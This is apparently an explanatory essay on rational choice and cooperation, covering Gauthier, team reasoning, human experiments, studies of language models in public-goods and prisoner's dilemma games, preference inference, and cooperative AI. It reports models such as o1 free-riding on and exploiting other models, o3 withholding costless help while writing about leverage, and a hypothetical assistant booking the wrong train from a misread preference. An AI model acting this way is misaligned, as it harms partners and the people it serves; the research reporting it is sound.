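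Clifton thinks advanced AI systems may be better than people at overcoming the first two problems. They could, for example, let others inspect copies of them, or jointly build a new system to carry out a treaty. If agents have no private information, can make commitments that depend on each other's commitments, and can use a shared lottery, they can reach in equilibrium any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, each could commit to cooperate if the other makes the same commitment.

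But there are usually many such outcomes, so the agents still have to settle on one. Better ways of making commitments could even lead agents to commit to incompatible demands or make threats more often. Clifton also considers agents that value another's losses, or would rather punish for ever than compromise. Such preferences make conflict more likely because they reduce the number of outcomes the agents prefer to fighting. The argument that the list of causes is complete, apart from a few implausible cases, is informal.

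### Should the norm be different?

Some philosophers and economists conclude that the standard theory gives the wrong advice in games. An agent who follows it always defects in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier proposed that a rational agent should instead be a constrained maximiser, disposed to cooperate with people she expects to cooperate and to defect against everyone else.

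Gauthier argued that we should choose the disposition with the higher expected utility. Suppose half the population are constrained maximisers, who recognise each other 80% of the time and mistake an ordinary maximiser for one of their own 20% of the time. When they recognise each other, each gets 3. When one makes the mistake, she gets 0 and the ordinary maximiser gets 4. In all other meetings both defect and get 1. Then

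constrained maximiser: 0.5 × (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1) + 0.5 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0) = 1.7

ordinary maximiser: 0.5 × (0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1) + 0.5 × 1 = 1.3

If ordinary maximisers could fool her half the time, the figures would be 1.55 and 1.75, and she would do better as one of them. The argument therefore depends on how well people can read each other's intentions.

The standard reply is that Gauthier has changed the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players choose only whether to cooperate. If they first choose a disposition that others can partly see, they are playing a different game, in which ordinary expected utility theory might also recommend becoming a constrained maximiser. If a constrained maximiser can still change her mind when she acts, defecting remains better for her by one unit. If she cooperates because she dislikes betraying trust, that dislike belongs in her payoffs, and she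 may not be in a prisoner's dilemma. Resolute choice faced a similar objection in the debate about money pumps.

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden proposed a different revision, called team reasoning. A player asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?", looks for the combination of choices that is best for the group, and does her part in it. In Hi-Lo, the best combination is for both to choose High. Gold and Colman point out that concern for the other player would not solve this game. Both players always get the same payoff, so giving weight to the other's interests leaves the payoffs unchanged and both equilibria remain. The objection that team reasoning just changes the payoffs therefore fails here. Team reasoning instead treats the pair, rather than each individual, as the agent choosing between outcomes.

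The reply is stronger in the prisoner's dilemma. If each player cared equally about both payoffs, each would value mutual cooperation at 3, one-sided cooperation at 2 and mutual defection at 1. Cooperation would then be better whatever the other did, but the players would no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma. A team reasoner can also end up with a lower payoff for herself. If the group's payoff is the sum of its members' payoffs, it is 4 when one player cooperates and 2 when neither does, so on Bacharach's theory she should cooperate even if she is sure that the other will defect. Sugden disagrees, arguing that a player should reason as part of a team only if she is assured that the others will too and everyone benefits.

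Team reasoning also doesn't explain why an individual should identify with the group. Instrumental rationality, which is about how an agent can best achieve its goals, can't settle this, because we first have to decide whose goals count. Gold and Colman think moral arguments for identifying with a group are more promising. This seems right, and it leaves the argument for defection intact for someone who cares only about her own payoff and has just one decision to make. But people can often change the game before they play it, by signing a contract, arranging to meet again or letting others check their intentions, and expected utility theory can recommend doing so.

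## Do more rational people and machines cooperate more?

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, so a proposer who expects this should offer as little as possible. People do not play this way. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) cites an average offer of about 40% across 37 studies in different cultures. The economist Colin Camerer reported in a 2003 review that responders reject offers below about 20% roughly half the time.

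A large offer can therefore be selfish. If responders always accept offers of 40% and reject offers of 20% half the time, a proposer who offers 40% keeps 60% of the money on average, while one who offers 20% keeps 40%. Rejecting a small offer violates none of the axioms, since utility can depend on fairness. The experiments are therefore evidence only against the assumption that people care about nothing except their own money.

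In the guessing game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. Two thirds of the average can't exceed 67, so no guess above that makes sense. If everyone realises this, no guess above 44 makes sense either, and so on down to 0, which is the only equilibrium. But when people first play, their average guess is about 37, so the winning number is about 25. Someone who expects the others to guess at random should guess 33, and someone who expects the others to guess 33 should guess 22. Most people seem to reason one or two steps ahead. A player who guesses 0 usually loses because she overestimates how many steps ahead the others reason.

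So people depart from game theory's predictions both because they care about more than their own payoff and because they reason only a few steps ahead. More careful reasoning could therefore make a selfish person cooperate less in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma but more in a repeated game. Affonso cites an average cooperation rate of about 37% in the single-round game.

### Consistent people in a repeated dilemma

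In *Rationality and Cooperation*, Moghaddasi Kelishomi, Sgroi and Sofianos (2026) tested whether people whose choices are more consistent do better in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They recruited 256 people for eight sessions in Nottingham. Each participant first made 25 choices about how to divide a budget between two accounts, each equally likely to be the one that paid out. They scored these choices with a stricter version of Afriat's index, which also penalises putting everything into the more expensive account. They then divided the participants in each session into quarters by score, and participants played only against others in their own quarter, without knowing it.

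Each player got 48 units if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the other player got 12. After each round, there was a 75% chance that the same pair would play again. Consider a player who thinks her partner will either always defect or follow grim trigger, which means cooperating until the other player defects and then always defecting. She can expect to earn more from grim trigger than from always defecting if she thinks there is more than about a 16% chance that her partner is following it. So cooperating was a good way to earn money unless she was very pessimistic about her partner.

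The researchers had planned in advance to compare the top quarter with everyone else. The two groups cooperated about equally often in the first round, but their cooperation rates then diverged. Over the 30 games (98 rounds in total), the top quarter cooperated 21 percentage points more often and earned 5.2 units more per round, or about £2 more altogether.

To find out why, Moghaddasi Kelishomi and colleagues matched each person's choices to one of four strategies: always defect, always cooperate, grim trigger and tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move. They attributed the remaining mismatches to two kinds of error. In an action error, a player does the opposite of what her strategy requires. In a transition error, she loses track of where she is in the strategy, for example by not noticing that it is time to retaliate.

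| | Top quarter | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the last games | almost 80% | about 50% |
| Action errors, first half | 8.5% | 12.5% |
| Action errors, second half | 2.4% | 8.5% |
| Transition errors, second half | 1.8% | 3.8% |
| Always defect, first half | 22% | 39% |
| Always defect, second half | 15% | 40% |

Small differences in action errors matter because one accidental defection can end cooperation for the rest of a game. At the error rates of the second half, a pair of players from the top quarter has an 82% chance of getting through four rounds without an action error, compared with 49% for a pair of the other players.

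The researchers conclude that consistent people cooperate more because they make fewer of these slips. This is probably part of the explanation, but the top quarter was also much less likely to use the strategy of always defecting, even in the first half. Frequent slips may have made harsh strategies more attractive to the others, as the researchers suggest, but the experiment doesn't test this separately. The evidence for their claim that the top quarter also improved faster is weaker. In a reanalysis that allowed for people sticking to a strategy over time, the difference in improvement was about the same size but not statistically significant.

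Consistency wasn't experimentally assigned, and the main comparisons don't adjust for intelligence, although intelligence was only mildly correlated with consistency. The top quarter also had the advantage of consistent partners, so we can't tell how well a consistent person would do among less consistent ones.

In an earlier study from 2019, Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Sofianos used a similar design to group people by intelligence, and found that only the more intelligent groups came to cooperate regularly. According to Moghaddasi Kelishomi and colleagues, the difference in the 2022 follow-up came mainly from transition errors, so intelligence helps people keep track of a strategy while consistency helps them carry it out. The table does not fit this division perfectly, because the less consistent participants also made significantly more transition errors in the second half, about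 twice as many. Cooperation rose slowly among Proto and colleagues' less intelligent participants, but the less consistent participants in Nottingham were no more willing to start a new game by cooperating at the end of the experiment than at the beginning.

### Agents that infer whom to help

Consistency helps a player carry out a strategy, but she also needs to know whom to cooperate with. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, simulated agents that use Bayes's rule for this. Each one, which they call a Bayesian Reciprocator, has the utility function

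U = own payoff + Σ bⱼ × (payoff of player j)

where bⱼ is its credence that player j has this same utility function. It cares about others to the extent that it thinks they are like itself.

Suppose that Bob, a reciprocator, can give up 1 unit to give Alice 3. His utility changes by −1 + 3b, where b is the weight he puts on her gain, so he gives if b is above 1/3. He starts with a credence of 50% that she is a reciprocator, 25% that she is selfish and 25% that she is an unconditional altruist. Agents do the opposite of what they intend 10% of the time. If Alice has the first chance to give and refuses, Bob's credence that she is a reciprocator falls to 17%, so he refuses too. But if Bob refused first, a reciprocator in Alice's position would also intend to refuse, so her refusal raises his credence to 64%. Bob can tell retaliation from selfishness in this way only if he works out what Alice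 believes about him.

The researchers let populations of these agents compete with selfish and altruistic ones in games with varying costs and benefits. The program copied agents with higher payoffs more often. When agents slipped 2.5% of the time, reciprocators became the most common type if each pair played at least three games, and selfish agents won if pairs played fewer. With nine games per pair, reciprocators stayed ahead at any slip rate below 30%. They also succeeded when agents never met twice but could watch one another, unless the observers misperceived 7.5% or more of what they saw.

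In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, reciprocators competed against strategies that included always defecting, tit-for-tat, and win-stay-lose-shift, which repeats a move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. Without reciprocators, cooperative strategies broke down at slip rates above about 10%. Reciprocators did best at slip rates of about 20–30%. Tit-for-tat retaliates after any defection, but a reciprocator weighs a defection against everything else it has seen. If Bob is 95% sure that Alice is a reciprocator and otherwise thinks she is selfish, one unexplained refusal lowers his confidence only to 68%, so he keeps giving.

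These agents use Bayes's rule to work out whom to help, but their willingness to help comes from their utility function. The selfish agents also maximise only their immediate payoff, so they can't cooperate now to gain later. A selfish agent that planned ahead would be a tougher rival. The reciprocators also have the advantage of starting with some credence in every type of player in the competition, so they avoid the misspecified models that Nachbar considered likely when players try to predict one another.

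### Reasoning models and public goods

In a public goods game, each player decides how much to pay into a common fund, which the organiser multiplies and divides equally among the players. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had language models play a single round in a group of four. Each player had 100 points and could keep them or contribute them all, and the fund doubled. A contribution therefore returned 50 points to the contributor and gave 50 to each of the other three. The researchers ran 100 trials with each model and compared models that reason before answering with similar ones that don't:

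| Models | Contributed without reasoning | Contributed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 23 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99 | 93 |

GPT-4o and o1 differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o write out its reasoning steps. With 15 steps, its contribution rate fell from 96% to 33%. This is better evidence that the reasoning caused the change. But in one of their examples, the last step GPT-4o listed was to ensure its self-interest. The prompt hadn't mentioned that aim, so the reasoning may have changed the model's aim as well as how well it pursued it.

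Li and Shirado then put GPT-4o and o1 into mixed groups for ten rounds. Within a group, o1 earned more by taking advantage of GPT-4o's contributions, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall. GPT-4o also contributed less as the rounds went on. The researchers had not told the models that they would play more than one round.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, used a longer game modelled on a 2006 experiment with people. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. Each copy had 20 tokens per round, and the fund grew by 60%. In each round a player could join either a group whose members could reward or punish one another or a group without sanctions. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about the same as the 18.3 that people had contributed, and GPT-4o contributed 13.7. Among the reasoning models, o1-mini contributed 5.4 and o1-preview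 9.2. In one of its explanations, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff.

But more reasoning didn't always mean less cooperation. OpenAI's o3-mini contributed 9.3 tokens at its lowest reasoning setting, 11.1 at the middle one and 12.6 at the highest, although the last figure comes from a single run. To enforce cooperation, people punished more often than they rewarded, while every model rewarded more often than it punished. If all seven players are in one group, a player who keeps her 20 tokens ends up with about 15 more than if she had contributed them. Each token that another player spends on punishing her takes 3 from her, so she no longer gains by free-riding if the other six spend one token each.

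### Newer models

Later results are more mixed. Affonso had 25 models play 38 games, including ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and the company that made a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than whether it was a reasoning model. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 39% of the time with or without reasoning turned on, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 26.5% of the time with it and 28.5% without it. Even with reasoning off, the models may have written a few sentences before choosing, which would reduce the difference.

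The range from 1.5% to 71.5% is hard to interpret because the models faced different opponents. Opus 4.6 and the other leading models played only against fixed strategies, with one trial in each condition, while GPT-5 Nano also played against other cheap models. Their behaviour within a game is more informative. Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection, and still cooperated in 57% of last rounds, compared with 10 to 20% for people. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round and never in the tenth, as a selfish player with a cooperative partner should. Opus 4.6 may value its partner's payoff, or it may simply not take into account that the game is ending, and Affonso's data can't distinguish these explanations.

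de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, tested Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 over 20 rounds. The choices of these reasoning models depended mainly on the partner's strategy and reputation. In the last round, their behaviour ranged from continued cooperation to consistent defection, depending on the model. They almost always cooperated in a different game, in which cooperating was best for each player whatever the other did. The older models without reasoning did so less reliably, so some of their defections can't have been selfish calculation.

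Two other studies found that cooperation can fail for reasons unrelated to what a model has to gain. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), models withheld help they could have given at no loss to themselves. OpenAI's o3 often wrote about leverage and bargaining, while GPT-4.1-mini rarely did and failed mainly because it was bad at the task. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B, without reasoning, cooperated in 99% of prisoner's dilemma rounds when it could see one past round and in 25% when it could see 80.

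A model's cooperation also depends heavily on the set-up. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round in *The Memory Curse* and contributed almost everything in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game. But in Affonso's games it cooperated only 14% of the time after its partner cooperated, and 22% after its partner defected. A fixed disposition to cooperate can't easily explain these results.

### Why the results seem to conflict

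The consistent people in Nottingham cooperated more and o1 cooperated less, but they faced different incentives. In Li and Shirado's single round, an agent that values only its own points loses 50 by contributing, whatever the others do. In Nottingham, a defector risked losing her partner's cooperation in later rounds. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also repeated their game, but they changed the players' labels every round, so nobody could identify a free-rider and stop cooperating with that player later. Without enough punishment, contributing nothing was still the best choice for a selfish player. Expected utility theory can therefore recommend both the cooperation in Nottingham and o1's free-riding.

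The studies also measure different things. The Nottingham score measures how consistent a person's choices are, and a perfectly consistent person can be generous or selfish. In Li and Shirado's game, contributing costs a player 50 points and gives the others 150 in total, so contributing has higher utility for anyone who values another player's point at more than a third of her own. GPT-4o's contributions fit a utility function that values others' points this much, and o1's refusals fit a more selfish one. We can't tell from the contribution rates alone which model is more rational.

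The prompts in both public goods studies described the payoffs but gave the models no goal, so the models had to infer one from their training or from the fact that the game awarded points. Li and Shirado suggest that training on human feedback teaches models to be generous, while reasoning techniques come partly from work on competitive games such as poker. This explanation is speculative, and it doesn't account for why reasoning hardly changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's choices.

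A better test would give the same model an explicit goal and vary only how much it reasons. If the model is told to maximise its own points, more reasoning should reduce its contributions in a single round and help it sustain cooperation with a partner who reciprocates. If it is told to maximise the group's points, more reasoning should bring its contributions close to 100%. Affonso planned to vary the models' stated goals but did not do so on a large scale.

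## What goes wrong when an AI system models people as rational?

Players in a laboratory game know what each outcome pays. Elsewhere, an AI system that helps people often has to infer what they want, and it can use their behaviour as evidence. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning, because it starts with behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

The system needs a model of how people turn preferences into actions. If it assumed that people always choose the best action, a single slip would rule out a person's real goal. Many researchers therefore use the noisily rational model, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which better actions are more likely but not certain:

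P(a) = exp(β × Q(a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(b))

Q(a) is the expected utility of taking action a and choosing the best actions afterwards, and the sum runs over all available actions b. If β is 0, the person chooses at random. The higher β is, the more reliably she picks the best action.

### Reading a mistake as a preference

Suppose a woman lives 20 minutes' walk from a station, where trains leave at 8:30 and 8:50. Every morning she leaves home at either 8:05 or 8:15, and leaving at 8:15 means missing the first train. An AI assistant considers two goals she might have. If she wants the 8:30 train, leaving at 8:05 is better by 2 units. If she prefers a longer breakfast and the 8:50 train, leaving at 8:15 is better by 2 units. With β = 1, she takes the better action with probability e² / (e² + 1), or 88%.

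The assistant starts by giving each goal a probability of 50%. When she leaves at 8:15, the odds that she wants the later train rise to 7.4 to 1, a probability of 88%. After five such mornings, the odds are about 22,000 to 1.

But perhaps she wants the 8:30 train and believes the walk takes only 10 minutes. She leaves at 8:15 and misses the train every day, so the assistant books her a seat on the 8:50. Random errors would tend to cancel out over many mornings, but a bias is in the same direction each time, so more data only make the assistant more confident in the wrong answer. Its model is misspecified, like that of the gambler who never considered that the coin might be fair.

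### Why behaviour is not enough

Adding the missing hypothesis does not let the assistant learn from her departures alone whether she wants the early train. Suppose it starts with a credence of 45% in each of the original two hypotheses and 10% in the hypothesis that she wants the early train but misjudges the walk. If she misjudges it, leaving at 8:15 looks better to her, say by 2 units, because she expects to catch the 8:30 anyway. The assistant soon rejects the hypothesis that she wants the early train and knows how long the walk takes. The remaining two hypotheses predict the same departures, so their odds stay at 4.5 to 1, or 82% and 18%, however many times it sees her leave the house.

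Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that this problem is general. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which includes all her skills and biases and turns R into behaviour p(R). An observer sees only p(R). Any reward function fits any behaviour, because some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour. Watching her in more situations doesn't help, since the result holds even if the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

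Many theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually deal with this by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Three very simple explanations fit anyone's behaviour:

- She wants nothing, and her planner just produces what she does.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and always chooses the best action.
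- She wants to avoid doing exactly what she does, and always chooses the worst action.

Each of these needs only a few more lines of code than a description of her behaviour. The second uses the same trick that makes a twitching robot an expected utility maximiser. Reversing both the reward function and the planner in any explanation also gives another explanation of the same behaviour that is about equally simple. We therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether a woman likes being punctual and usually manages it, or hates being punctual and is very bad at avoiding it.

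The proofs assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could design one in which the right explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the right explanation is more complex than the three above. It would have to specify, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This argument is plausible, and the mirror-image problem remains even if the argument fails.

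People judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. One such assumption might be that people run for a train only if they want to catch it. Suppose the woman would run on 80% of mornings if she wanted the 8:30 and saw that she was late, and on 5% if she wanted the 8:50. If the assistant saw her run once, its credence that she misjudges the walk would rise from 18% to 78%. Her behaviour can't justify the assumption by itself, because she might just enjoy running. An assistant that asks her which train she wants is also assuming that people usually answer such questions truthfully. Other researchers have assumed that people's planning is close to noisily rational and used data to correct the details.

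### How much harm does a slightly wrong model do?

No model of human planning will be exactly right, so it matters whether small errors in the model lead to small errors about what people want. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that they may not. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. It is 0 if both rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order, and around 0.5 if they have almost nothing to do with each other. For the noisily rational model, they found:

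| What is slightly wrong | Possible error in the inferred reward |
|---|---|
| The record of how the person behaves | close to 1 |
| How much she discounts the future | about 0.5 |
| What her actions lead to | about 0.5 |
| β, her reliability | 0 |

The first error can happen when one person leaves early on 51% of mornings and another does so on 49%. The model assigns them opposite preferences, although a few unusual mornings could account for the difference. The mistake is harmless if they hardly care which train they catch, but it can do harm if they have strong preferences and choose nearly at random because they are very distracted.

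The second error, which is less obvious, comes from assuming a slightly wrong discount rate. Suppose a person counts a reward at the next step as worth 90% of the same reward now. She is indifferent between doing nothing and giving up 900 units now to get 1,000 at the next step. A system that assumes 91% will infer from her indifference that the return is only 989 units. At her real discount rate, a return of 989 would make the option about 10 units worse than doing nothing, which could outweigh everything the system has inferred correctly. With larger sums, an even smaller error in the discount rate would have the same effect. Published estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely, so errors of this kind are likely.

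The commuter's assistant made the third kind of error, because it assumed she knew how long the walk takes. An error in β is harmless because doubling β halves the inferred strength of every preference but doesn't change their order.

These worst cases show that a tiny error can be disastrous, but not that it usually is. Skalse and Abate suggest that researchers might avoid some problems by ruling out certain reward functions in advance, provided they don't rule out the true one. They also recommend checking inferred rewards carefully and combining behaviour with other evidence.

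### Cooperating with imperfect partners

Wrong expectations about people can cause trouble even when everyone has the same known goal. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) gave an early demonstration in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. They used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and score points for each onion soup they deliver. Some agents learned by playing with copies of themselves or with a group of other agents. Others learned by playing with a program trained on recorded games to imitate people.

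A player who has prepared for an opponent's best possible reply can only benefit from the opponent's mistakes, but in a shared task, a partner's mistakes can ruin a plan that depends on her. The agents that had learned without human data scored very well when paired with copies of themselves, and much worse with a second imitation program that stood in for a person. In one kitchen they used only one of two pots, and waited beside it while their partner filled the other. In another they would walk round the room in only one direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

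The researchers then paired 60 people with the agents. Agents that had trained with the human model did better in three of five kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. The advantage was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because real people learned to work around the agents' habits. The human model may also have helped just by being less predictable than a trained agent. Carroll and colleagues doubted this, because training with a group of varied agents had not solved the problem.

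These agents were small networks, each trained for a single kitchen, and later researchers improved on them by choosing the training partners more carefully. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), an agent trained with a diverse group still ignored a partner who wanted to make tomato soup, and spoiled the soup by adding onions. All its training partners had been trying to score as many points as possible. The proposed solution was to add partners with other preferences, even ones that lower the score. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), an agent trained on a range of conventions scored higher with people in one kitchen than an expert human partner did, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.045). Variety in training can therefore help a great deal if it covers the ways people actually differ.

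### Mistaking an error for spite

Inference is harder when people's interests conflict, because what someone does also depends on what she believes about the other side. Negotiators often assume that whatever one side gains the other must lose, which is called the fixed-pie error. Clifton warns that an AI system could mistake this error for spite.

Suppose a proposal gives a negotiator 2 units and the other side 8. She rejects it because she thinks that anything the other side wants so much must be bad for her. A system that assumes she understood the proposal will explain her refusal with a weight w on the other side's gains such that 2 + 8w < 0. That puts w below −1/4, so the system infers that she likes to see the other side lose. If it then negotiates for her, it will count 10 units of damage to the other side as a benefit of more than 2.5 units to her, and will therefore run a greater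 risk of a conflict she never wanted. Clifton offers this as a plausible danger, not an experimental finding.

### What language models expect of people

A language model also has to predict people, whether it is giving advice or standing in for participants in a survey. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, asked models to predict choices between gambles in the 9,831 problems that Peterson and colleagues had used. They then compared the predictions with people's actual choices and with the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher average payoff:

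| | Correlation with the rule | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, immediate answer | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, with reasoning | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o, with reasoning | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| People | 0.48 | |

With reasoning, the models predicted that people would nearly always follow the rule. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers were closer to what people had done.

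Part of the gap arises because a reasoning model gave the same prediction every time, so if 60% of people chose a gamble, it might predict that everyone would. But the results were similar when the researchers asked for percentages. The rule is also stricter than expected utility theory, which allows people to be cautious about money.

In a second task, the models had to infer what someone liked from what she chose. With reasoning, GPT-4o made inferences that correlated at 0.97 with those of human participants, who also tend to assume that other people are rational. A model can therefore seem to people to understand them very well and still predict their behaviour badly.

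All these models date from 2024, and the newer evidence is less direct. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) used a game in which players try to guess two thirds of the average guess. A model's guess shows how many steps ahead it expects the others to reason. A model could treat people as less rational than itself and still overestimate them, so the conclusion in the title doesn't settle whether models expect too much of people. For example, a model might guess 0 against copies of itself and 15 against people, when a guess of about 25 would win against people.

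Other recent tests examine the choices that models make themselves, which matter if researchers use models as substitutes for people. Tak and colleagues found that the reasoning models they tested tended to maximise expected gains, and noted that human-like biases may be desirable in a simulation. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models, including GPT 5.4, choose between standard and premium products. Like people, every model chose the premium product more often when the purchase was described as a treat or the context was changed in a similar way. According to the theory that the researchers tested, people do this because they pay less attention to price and more to quality. Only 26% of the combinations of model and context showed both of these changes in attention, about as many as one would expect if each change were equally likely to go either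 way. A model can therefore reproduce a human bias in one experiment and still respond quite differently from people when prices change.

### Modelling people's limits

An AI system can also infer a person's planning limits and her preferences together. Owain Evans and colleagues did this in 2015 for people who plan only a few steps ahead or who discount the future hyperbolically, meaning that immediate rewards have an especially strong pull. Suppose a man values a reward at its pleasure divided by (1 + the minutes until he gets it). Lunch at a salad bar 15 minutes away gives him a pleasure of 10, and a doughnut gives him 5. One doughnut shop is 8 minutes away in the other direction, and another is on the way to the salad bar, 10 minutes from where he starts.

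At the start, the salad is worth 10/16 = 0.63 to him and the nearest doughnut 5/9 = 0.56, so he sets out for the salad bar. When he reaches the second doughnut shop, a doughnut is worth 5 and the salad, still 5 minutes away, only 10/6 = 1.7, so he goes in. A system that assumes his preferences are consistent, apart from random slips, will probably infer that he prefers doughnuts, and may order him one the next day. But if he had wanted a doughnut all along, he would have gone to the nearer shop. A system that allows for hyperbolic discounting can explain both his route and where he ended up, and could help him by suggesting a different street.

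The system needs a source for its assumptions about the limits of human planning, and one possibility is resource rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this approach extremely difficult in practice, and object that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

A detailed model of a person can also do more harm than a crude one if it is wrong. Carroll and colleagues built an agent that planned its moves by predicting its partner's. The agent cooperated well when they gave it the exact program that controlled its partner, but it got stuck in loops when they gave it an imitation trained on different recordings. Similarly, an assistant that is sure the commuter misjudges how long her walk takes could wake her ten minutes early when she never wanted to catch that train.

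## What do researchers on cooperative AI assume, and with what reservations?

An assistant that serves one person has to model that person. When many AI systems act for different people, they also have to model one another, and everyone can end up worse off even if each system serves its own user well. Researchers on cooperative AI try to prevent such outcomes and to build systems that help people cooperate. They define cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to reach its goals in ways that also promote joint welfare, across many settings and with many kinds of agents. The Overcooked agents had little cooperative intelligence because they did well only with copies of themselves.

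### Why the field borrows the standard theory

Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, set out a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, an organisation that works on the worst risks from advanced AI. The agenda covers wars, extortion and arms races between actors with powerful AI. Game theory gives such failures a common description. Suppose that two players each cooperate or defect. Each gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the other gets S. On the definition that Clifton adopts, the game is a social dilemma if R is greater than both P and S, 2R is greater than T + S, and at least one of these is positive:

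greed = T − R

fear = P − S

Greed is what a player gains by defecting against someone who cooperates, and fear is what she gains by defecting against someone who defects. Three standard games differ in which of the two is positive:

| | R | S | T | P | Greed | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 0 | −2 | 1 | −10 | 1 | −8 |

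Whether reassurance can remedy a failure to cooperate depends on the game. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, and each will cooperate if she is confident that the other will, so reassurance helps. In chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and reassurance does harm because a driver who is confident that the other will swerve has a reason to drive on. In the prisoner's dilemma, reassurance makes no difference.

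The theory can also show that an explanation of conflict is incomplete, such as the claim that countries fight because they want something they can't divide. Clifton gives an example from the political scientist Robert Powell. Suppose that A and B want an indivisible territory worth 100, that A would win a war with a probability of 70%, and that fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 10. War is worth 60 to A and 20 to B. Both would do better to let a computer they trust simulate the war once and give the territory to the simulated winner, which is worth 70 to A and 30 to B. Rational countries would therefore need some further reason to fight, such as private information or an inability to make binding promises.

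In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) use game theory to argue that giving every AI system nearly the right goal isn't enough. In their example, two systems each supply one part of a service and choose its quality, from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its worse part. Each system's utility is the quality of the service, plus 4 if its own part is the worse one, or plus 2 if both parts are equally good. If both choose 7, each gets 9, but either could get 10 by lowering its part to 6. As in the traveller's dilemma, this undercutting continues until both choose 0, the only equilibrium.

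Here too, expected utility theory alone doesn't imply this result, because a system need not expect the other to choose 0. But Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that typical learning algorithms, which adjust each system to increase its own utility, would also converge on 0. So the danger exists even if the systems have no common knowledge of each other's rationality.

### How AI agents differ from the usual players

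Game theorists usually assume players can't read one another's minds. But software agents may be able to read one another's code, and they may meet exact copies of themselves. Conitzer and Oesterheld think these differences create new ways to cooperate and new problems for game theory.

Suppose two people each submit a program to play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, and each program can read the other. A program could cooperate only if the other's code is identical to its own. If both people submit this program, both programs cooperate, and neither person can gain by submitting something else. But a trivial difference in the code would make both programs defect. Oesterheld proposed a more robust program in 2019. It cooperates with a probability of 1%, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating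 it, and so on, until one of the simulated programs cooperates without running a further simulation. Each program in the chain then copies the choice of the one it simulated, so both original programs cooperate. If a player gets 4 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 when both cooperate and 1 when both defect, a program that always defects gets an average of 0.01 × 4 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.03 against Oesterheld's program, compared with 3 for cooperating.

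This result assumes that the people who choose the programs are rational, and it does not explain how a learning system would come to behave this way. Conitzer and Oesterheld report that standard learning algorithms have tended to learn mutual defection, both in repeated games and in games between programs.

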